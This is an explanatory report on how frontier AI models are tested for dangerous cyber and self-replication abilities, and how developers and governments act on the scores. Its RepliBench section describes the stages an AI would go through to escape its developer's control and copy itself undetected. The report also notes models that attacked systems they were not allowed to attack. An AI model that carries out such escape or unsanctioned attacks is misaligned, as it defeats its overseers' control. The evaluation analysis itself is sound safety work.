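Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI then tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. The first version never finished Cooling Tower, but AISI notes that it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

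AISI's May post reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The first published count was 2. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) compared that count with Mythos Preview's 3 and concluded that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good. A difference of one run can't support any ranking of the two models.

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published test results for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. Four other publicly released models had already completed it, and the two strongest results were 6 and 7 completions in 10 attempts.

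Puzzles and ranges can give different impressions of the same model. GLM-5.2, whose trained weights anyone can download, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's puzzles. On the range The Last Ones, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is three months older than Opus 4.6. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the security skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

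Kimi K3 shows the opposite mismatch. The two institutes gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and it never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing. The most capable models did so for 20 on average. Yet Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once. A network attack can succeed without the hardest security skills if the network contains easier weaknesses.

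The security company Irregular has also seen models do well on individual tasks but fail when they must combine them in sequence or repair their own errors. The failures described in Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* suggest that tests of separate tasks overestimate operational risk, because a model that passes them but can't combine the tasks is less dangerous than its scores imply. *CyScenarioBench* itself concludes that such tests underestimate the risk. Newer models fail this way less often. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes 7 of 11 long scenarios.

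### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. If a model completes 3 of 10, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 7% to 65%. A model with a success rate at the lower end would complete 3 or more attempts only 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper end would complete 3 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

| Model on The Last Ones | Completed | Exact 95% interval |
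|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| Best result reported in July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely. If both versions had the same true success rate, their nine completions would still split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. These runs alone therefore don't establish that the later checkpoint is better at The Last Ones. Its success on Cooling Tower makes an improvement more plausible, but that count is also small.

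Two models can differ clearly even when their intervals overlap. The intervals for Kimi K3 and the best model also overlap slightly, but two equally able models would produce a split as uneven as 1 and 7 only about 2% of the time. The step counts also support a difference, as the most capable US models reached 28.5 steps on average, against Kimi K3's 17.

More attempts would make real differences between models easier to detect. An evaluator would need about 42 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. AISI puts the cost of a full-length run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 42 attempts would cost about $3,600. Newer models may cost more, and staff have to check the runs, but the computing cost alone is small for a result that governments use to warn companies about a threat.

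Extra attempts on The Last Ones can't make up for having so few ranges. The intervals in the table account for chance variation between runs, but not for the choice of network. A model that happens to handle this network well might complete it in 90 of 100 attempts and still fail on most others. AISI didn't calculate time horizons from its ranges because it had only two.

### Missing defenders

The Last Ones has no staff watching for intruders and none of the defensive software that many companies use, so a model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also built an attack path into the network, so a solution always exists. On a real network, a model might have to search without knowing whether there is a way in.

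AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone directs it to and gives it access. AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, and it repeated in its May post that the evidence doesn't show how these abilities would carry over to defended real-world networks.

A small chance of detection at each step could greatly lower a model's success rate over a long attack. If each of the 32 steps carried an independent 5% chance that a defender would notice the attacker and shut it out, the attacker would avoid detection on all 32 steps only 19% of the time. A model that completes the undefended range in 60% of its attempts would then succeed in about 12%. With a 2% chance per step, it would succeed in about 31%. Nobody has measured these chances for The Last Ones. They would depend on how quietly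 a model works, and the range gives it no reason to be quiet.

Even 12% could be alarming if an attacker can try hundreds of companies. The range may also be harder than a real attack in some ways. The model works alone, whereas a criminal could step in when it gets stuck. Criminals also may not need to take over the whole network, because they could steal valuable data long before the last step. The model completes 22 steps on average, so counting only its 3 full completions in 10 attempts could understate the danger.

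The lack of defences also makes the range less useful for comparing the strongest models. In April 2026, AISI expected that undefended ranges would soon be too easy for this comparison, and said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intruders. A larger AISI test in July linked three simulated environments, and OpenAI reports that some models in it went beyond the systems they were allowed to attack. But AISI announced no results from a defended range in the posts listed on its blog up to 26 October 2026. Its September post on GPT-6 Astra reports how often the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, which is evidence of the model's inclination more than its ability.

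### The steps of self-replication

The threat model for self-replication is an AI system that escapes its developer's control, copies itself to computers the developer doesn't manage, and keeps running there. AISI published RepliBench in April 2025 to measure the abilities this would require. Each of its 20 evaluations covers a small part of the process.

AISI groups its tasks into four stages: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto the new machines, and keeping access to them. Each task is a simplified version of one step, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing the identity checks that financial services require. The model succeeds if it completes that step, whether or not it could have completed the earlier ones.

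AISI has reported results over time for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models reached more than 60% by summer 2025. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves and keeping access. AISI judged these models unlikely to replicate in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in order without anyone noticing. It had also seen no model try to replicate without prompting, but this concerns models' inclinations rather than their abilities.

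A model that scores 60% on the components can have a much lower chance of replicating, because it has to complete every stage. If it had a 60% chance at each of the four stages, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. An average can also hide a weak stage. A hypothetical model with a 90% chance at each of the first two stages and 30% at each of the last two would still average 60%, but it would complete all four only about 7% of the time.

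Multiplying the scores can also give a figure that is too low. If that same model could make five independent attempts at each of the last two stages, its chance of passing each would rise from 30% to 83%, and its chance of completing the sequence would rise to 56%. But a failed attempt might alert someone, or a cloud provider might close the account, before the model can try again. The same component scores are therefore compatible with very different risks, depending on whether the model can retry.

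Testing the steps separately also removes the work of connecting them. A model given a ready-made account at the start of the copying task doesn't have to use the one it would have opened itself, which might have too little money or the wrong kind of machine. The ranges measure this kind of difficulty for cyber-attacks. A comparable test for self-replication would run all four stages in one simulated environment, starting each stage from what the model achieved in the previous one.

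When a model fails one component of a self-replication test, the failure is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the model may not need that component to replicate. An open-weight model doesn't have to steal its weights, because anyone can download them. A human accomplice could rent the computers, and a model that fails one provider's identity checks might find another provider that doesn't have any.

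An example from Cybench shows how outside help can make up for a model's failure. Zhang and colleagues split a challenge into five questions, and GPT-4o failed the one that asked which file contained a particular flaw. The next question named the file, and the model answered the remaining questions correctly and obtained the flag. The failure would have mattered if the model had been working alone, but someone who already knew which file contained the flaw could have told it.

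A system acting alone can't replicate without getting a copy of itself to run on another machine, so repeated failure at that stage, across many different setups, would be substantial evidence against the threat of self-replication. Failure to pass one particular identity check would not be substantial evidence, because there are many other ways to get a computer.

As of 26 October 2026, AISI's blog lists no self-replication result newer than RepliBench's, so the public scores above 60% still describe models from summer 2025. No model could complete The Last Ones then, but the best models now complete it in most attempts, so the 2025 scores probably understate how well current models would do on RepliBench.

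## How developers and governments turn scores into decisions

Test results, such as completing a cyber range or scoring 60% on RepliBench, are only part of what developers consider when deciding what to do about a model. Their safety policies combine scores with other evidence and leave the conclusion to people inside the company. Governments run some of the same tests but can seldom force a company to act on the results.

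### How a score enters a company's policy

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025): biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attack, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold, defined in words. For biology, High means that a model can give people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 could. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

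No test measures "meaningful help" directly, so OpenAI uses automated tests as proxies. For each test, it sets an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies. OpenAI's top management can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

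OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how this works in practice. OpenAI gave Astra four tests for the High threshold in biology.

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
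| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some questions about dangerous biology, which lowers their scores but not their ability. It therefore counts each refusal as a correct answer. On the 60 tacit-knowledge questions, this rule determines whether Astra reaches 80%. The percentages imply that Astra answered 38 questions correctly, refused 16 and got 6 wrong. The rule seems justified here, because Astra would have reached 80% if it knew the answers to just 10 of the 16 questions it refused.

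The inference from these scores to the capability threshold is harder to defend. OpenAI set three of the four indicative thresholds at roughly the score that only one expert in five exceeds. It tested 12 experts on the unpublished protocols, so that level depends on the scores of two or three people. The High threshold concerns whether a model helps novices make a weapon, which is different from outscoring experts on written questions. OpenAI links the two by hypothesizing that hands-on laboratory knowledge is one of the main obstacles for novices. As a precaution, it treats Astra as High, but it accepts that laboratory studies may eventually change that conclusion.

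Anthropic relies more on written argument under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. It publishes periodic risk reports that combine test results with staff surveys and signs of acceleration in its own research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, and the company runs early-warning evaluations with alert thresholds below those levels. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber-attacks, but Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the critical level. A margin like this gives a company time to prepare safeguards, as long as models don't improve by more than that margin from one test to the next.

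All these policies leave room for discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases like "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. These scores involve judgement, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

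The finding about discretion fits OpenAI's framework well. OpenAI says its decisions reflect "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so nobody could work out Astra's classification from its scores alone. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

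### Ruling a danger out

Developers usually argue that a model is below a threshold by showing that it fails a task any model above the threshold should be able to do. This is called rule-out reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, places GPT-5.6 Sol below the Critical threshold for cyber-attacks because, in tests, the model could find flaws and build pieces of an attack but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a well-protected target by itself.

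In rule-in reasoning, evaluators choose a task that no model below the threshold could do, and treat success as evidence that the model is above it. Such a task should be at least as hard as the dangerous activity, whereas a task used to rule a capability out should be easier, because a model that fails the easier task probably can't carry out the activity.

A model that fails every run of a small test may still be able to succeed fairly often. Suppose it attempts an attack in 10 independent runs and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 10 failures is (1 − p)^10. When p is 26%, that chance is still about 5%, so evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is no higher than about 26%.

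| Independent runs, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The earlier intervals for The Last Ones split the 5% between a lower and an upper end, which would put the limit for 10 failures at 31%. A one-sided limit suits rule-out reasoning better because the developer only needs to know how high the rate could be.

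A criminal who could make ten attempts, each with a 26% chance of success, would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Even at 5% per attempt, the chance would be about 40%. If an attacker can easily repeat an attack, the developer needs hundreds of test runs without a success, or other evidence that the attacker could not succeed.

As with The Last Ones, more runs reduce only the uncertainty due to chance, and not the uncertainty about other networks or better scaffolds.

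OpenAI used rule-out reasoning to place Astra below Critical for biology. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four current tests. On one, which involves predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, its best score was 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and difficult to set. It set three of them partly from a survey of 14 outside experts, so a low score on those tests rules out Critical only if the experts judged the level correctly.

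Astra scored 0% on a test that OpenAI is retiring, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%. Since Astra is the more capable model, its low score may reflect something other than a lack of ability.

### When the tests run out

Developers rule out a dangerous capability by pointing to tests the model fails, and this reasoning stops working once the model passes nearly all of them. The developer can then build harder tests, ask experts for a judgement, or, as a precaution, treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI did all three for Astra's cyber ability.

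On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It cited several days of internal evaluations and expert opinion. OpenAI did not claim that Astra had reached the threshold, but it paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring every setting in which Astra acted as an agent.

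*Path to Astra* (2026) describes the rule-in evidence that OpenAI then gathered. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, so it built a replacement test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

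In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser's isolation and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary account full control. OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September.

These attacks are much stronger evidence of danger than the perfect benchmark score, because Astra had to discover the flaws itself. But one definition of Critical requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's published examples come from a few pieces of software. Generalising from a few systems to many requires expert judgement. A mistaken judgement here would have made OpenAI too cautious, which is safer than not being cautious enough.

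OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had already paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September, with limits on who could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

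Whether this complied with the framework depends on when the threshold applied. OpenAI still called its evidence preliminary on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its framework requires extra safeguards, but no halt, for a model that OpenAI only expects to reach Critical. "Cannot rule out" therefore gave OpenAI a reason to act early without triggering the strictest response.

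OpenAI had also expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the document in August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review at each stage from training to release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable.

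Anthropic had the same problem when testing AI research ability. In an earlier system card, it acknowledged that all its tests of this ability were close to saturation, and reported that the median estimate among heavy internal users was that their productivity had doubled. Anthropic then used a staff survey as part of the argument in its February 2026 risk report.

METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's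 case depended heavily on evidence the company didn't publish. A survey that replaces a saturated test needs as much evidence of validity as the test does.

### The dispute over acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Before November 2026, the company had found no sustained twofold speed-up in its own progress, although its estimates were approaching that level. The newsletter thezvi cites a figure of at least 1.5 times from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) cites 1.7 times from the card for Haiku 5.5.

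METR published an outside assessment on 5 November. Its staff had studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of computing use. They also interviewed about 15 key employees.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the earlier rate, the past year's gain would have taken almost two years.

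METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes the gap between its figure of 1.9 and the 1.7 in the Haiku card to newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training between July and October. An outsider with access only to released models would have calculated a lower figure.

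The index can show that progress sped up, but not why. METR is confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses to train models. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, though this estimate is very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, its help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the original.

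Some of the acceleration may come from the way METR measured it. METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast. If the normal pace were a quarter higher than the pace measured for 2023 to 2025, the acceleration would be about 1.5-fold instead of 1.9-fold. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check. Developers can train models most effectively on such tasks, so the index may have risen faster than ability at messier work.

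Someone looking only at released models could also argue that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump, perhaps because of its size, and that progress then continued at its old rate. A post on thezvi argues that the unreleased models refute this. Continued fast progress after Mythos would count against a one-time jump, but people outside Anthropic can't examine those models.

Staff estimates are much higher. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees using the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. If AI makes half the work in a project 12 times as fast, but the other half, such as waiting for experiments, takes as long as before, the project finishes only about 1.85 times as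 fast.

People may also mistake speed for value. In a survey by METR (2026), participants reported that AI tools made them a median of 3 times faster but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier fourfold figure and argues that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to help as much as having all employees work four times as fast at everything.

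Code output is an uncertain guide to the pace of progress, though it might seem a more objective measure. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a member of METR's staff, calculates that this implies each researcher's effective output more than doubled, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, doubling researchers' output need not double the pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments.

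METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public can't check it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate too. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave readers dependent on METR's judgement, especially for the claim that AI caused most of the speed-up.

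METR has some independence. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, although AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. It also publicly criticised Anthropic, concluding that the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

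Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI had sped up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where the company stands relative to its policy.

If the threshold is a twofold speed-up, the published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether it has been reached. The answer also depends on whether the threshold counts all acceleration or only the part that AI causes. METR's central estimate is close to two for all acceleration and about 1.7 for AI's part.

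The same evidence would be interpreted differently under OpenAI's thresholds. Its Critical level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman AI researcher or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. A 1.9-fold speed-up is well short of the second condition. OpenAI judged that Astra did not reach even the High level, which it defines as equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

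### What governments ask for

The UK's AISI and the US CAISI test some models before release, with the developers' cooperation. The test results can inform a company's decision but don't bind it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a case in which it mattered that the results weren't binding. When AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's refusals on a wide range of requests.

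OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its final safeguards blocked every serious jailbreak it had verified. AISI could not properly test the final version, but OpenAI released the model to the public anyway. The safeguards may have worked, but Transformer objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for it and that no law obliged the company to listen to AISI.

The institutes have also run several joint testing exercises through an international network. In a 2025 exercise, they tested AI agents for fraud, cyber-attack skills and leaks of sensitive information. They did this to learn how choices of method change the results, not to rank models or approve their release. Such work matters for reference benchmarks because two institutes can't rely on each other's scores if small differences in setup change them.

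The European Union's AI Act legally requires providers to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. Providers can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which calls for evaluations with high internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means the result is an accurate measurement within the test itself, free of methodological errors, while external validity concerns whether the result holds outside the test. Reproducibility means another team using the same data, code and conditions would get consistent results.

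These standards are an improvement over asking only whether a company ran a test. But the Code doesn't set a score at which a company must stop. Signatories define their own risk levels and criteria for accepting risk, so a company can still evaluate a model rigorously and then apply lenient criteria to the results.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is legally unclear what counts as one. The fines give voluntary commitments some force, but they also give companies a reason to keep those commitments vague, because specific ones are easier to break.

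In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), separate from its Preparedness Framework, to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. The new framework uses legal thresholds for computing power, while the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and covers practices that go beyond the law. Astra's Critical designation, the best-known threshold decision of 2026, came under the Preparedness Framework, so a regulator may not be able to enforce it.

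| Use of evaluations | Legal force | Who decides what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety policies | Voluntary, unless a law holds the company to them | The company |
| AISI and CAISI tests before release | Voluntary | The company |
| Joint exercises of the international network | Voluntary | The institutes, about methods only |
| EU AI Act | Binding on providers of models with systemic risk | The provider, under the European Commission's supervision |
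| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | The signatory, under criteria it sets |
| California's SB 53 | Binding on large developers | The company, with fines for violating its own framework |

### Whether companies act on outside findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, examines how companies respond to evaluations by outsiders. Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 449 reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about advanced models. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard under the companies' own policies.

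Casper and colleagues found that 179 of 211 adverse findings met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate company response in public documents. They documented some use in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% can include findings that companies acted on. A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly credited the outside finding. A company that fixed a flaw quietly, or announced a fix without naming the evaluator who prompted it, would count as not having responded. Companies sometimes have good reasons for silence, since describing a fix can tell attackers where to look.

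The researchers also had to judge which findings were significant and which responses were proportionate, and others might judge differently. Even if every classification is right, the true number of significant findings without an adequate response could be anywhere from zero to 154.

The other 25 findings don't prove success either, because a documented measure may not work. OpenAI publicly claimed to have fixed the jailbreak that AISI found in GPT-5.5, but AISI couldn't confirm the fix. To find out how often companies act on findings, researchers would need access to the companies' internal records and permission to repeat the original test after each fix.

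## Why a test run can understate what a model can do

When a developer rules out a dangerous capability, its evidence is that the model failed tests for it, but a model can fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability. For example, it may refuse the task or reach its compute limit before finishing. Evaluators call removing such obstacles elicitation. They want a score close to what a skilled and determined user could get from the model.

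Elicitation is never complete, because nobody can try every prompt, scaffold and budget. OpenAI therefore describes its results for GPT-6 Astra as a lower bound, and warns that longer runs, further training or a different scaffold could bring out behaviour that neither its staff nor outside testers saw. Cheating can raise a score, so a score is a lower bound only if the model passed without cheating. The gap between a model's score and its ability can be a fraction of a percentage point or most of the score, so evaluators need to measure it for each kind of test.

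### Simple scaffolds and commercial coding agents

Barnett and Thiergart cite a case in which a better scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score more than tenfold. If METR's scaffolds were that far behind the best ones, its time horizons would be much too short.

METR often tests models with simple scaffolds, whereas many programmers use commercial coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which the companies develop alongside their models. The April 2026 forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* attributed much of the progress that programmers noticed during 2025 to these agents. It concluded that METR's chart had underestimated the best AI systems since May 2025 because METR didn't test the agents.

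The writers soon corrected the post. METR had tested both products and found no significant difference from its own scaffolds, including when it ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. A METR employee confirmed this in a reply and added that METR had earlier done the same with scaffolds from the research literature. METR also lists both products among the scaffolds it may choose when preparing to test a new model.

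This is good evidence against a large error in METR's horizons, at least for the models compared. It doesn't show that the scaffolds are equally good, because a suite with so few long tasks could easily miss a moderate difference. The result may also be specific to METR's tasks. One commenter noted that scores on Terminal-Bench, a public test of work done through typed commands, vary a lot between scaffolds. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so they may not need the features that help an agent navigate a company's existing code.

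The comparison also differs from the GPT-4 Turbo case because METR's staff already adjust their simple scaffolds before each evaluation. Switching between competent scaffolds may change a score little, even though replacing a poor scaffold with a competent one can change it greatly.

### What a larger computing budget adds

Evaluators measure computing budgets in tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI needs to cap each run at 2.5 million tokens to calculate a cyber time horizon, a limit that attackers don't have to observe.

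AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI and Irregular had already run with far larger budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (steps by the agent). Both used scaffolds that let the model keep track of a long history. Older models gained somewhat from the extra budget, and newer ones gained more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

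Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the last. AISI's runs were still inexpensive, at about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 puzzles would cost about $3,550, though newer models may cost more.

AISI's larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), also covered other subjects. It tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five public benchmarks, and added AISI's earlier results on cyber puzzles and on The Last Ones, its simulated company network. On the public benchmarks, every model used the same simple scaffold. When the record of a run grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model, so the run could continue when the full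 record was too long to read at once. Each model made ten attempts per task, and in five of them it was told whether each answer was correct.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit, tokens | Raised limit, tokens | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
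| TerminalBench | Work through typed commands | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual limits are already generous. AISI's summary of the research, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the limit on the same two benchmarks from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. HealthBench's usual limit is tiny, yet a limit hundreds of times larger added almost nothing to performance. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack.

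The FrontierMath result is the least certain, since it comes from only 12 problems and has a reported spread of ±11 points. The cyber result is stronger. All ten models that attempted the puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds.

A token cap also distorts time horizons, because longer tasks need more tokens and so are cut off first. AISI found, across 78 of its own puzzles and 211 of METR's tasks, that agents use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on an hour-long task, and would use billions on a week of work. No model completed The Last Ones, which takes an expert 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. But task length only loosely predicts token use, as Claude Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's puzzles of eight hours or more within the 2.5-million-token cap.

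AISI recalculated its 80% cyber horizons with a limit of 50 million tokens. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the horizon for the most capable models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. In July 2026, when MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported on the research, AISI was advising readers to interpret every estimate of cyber risk together with the budget used to produce it.

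The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation that depends on the shape of the fitted curve, because the longest puzzle in AISI's suite takes only 12 hours. The results show that the cap lowers the horizon substantially, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

The token cap also makes progress look slower, because a small budget lowers the measured performance of newer models more than that of older ones. For models from the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Correcting for a difference of that size would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half months.

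McFadyen and colleagues examined where newer models' advantage comes from, counting a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its runs solved it. Newer models reached more tasks on all six benchmarks analysed and solved those tasks more consistently on all but HealthBench. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. A developer that tests every new model at its old budget could therefore miss hard tasks that have just come within reach.

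This problem may affect METR's horizons less. METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens, and the software results in the table suggest that raising the budget eventually stops helping. But AISI found the same link between task length and tokens in METR's tasks, so a budget that was ample for two-hour tasks may be too small for week-long ones.

The right budget depends on the threat. Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 100 attempts at $2 each produce 2 successes, and 100 attempts at $10 each produce 30. The first budget costs $100 per success and the second about $33, so a criminal gang would prefer the larger budget. Beyond some budget, the cost per success rises again, because the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. This calculation suits attackers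 who want a profit, but a hostile state might pay thousands of dollars for one success, so a test meant to rule out that a model could help a state needs a much larger budget.

### How many tries the model gets

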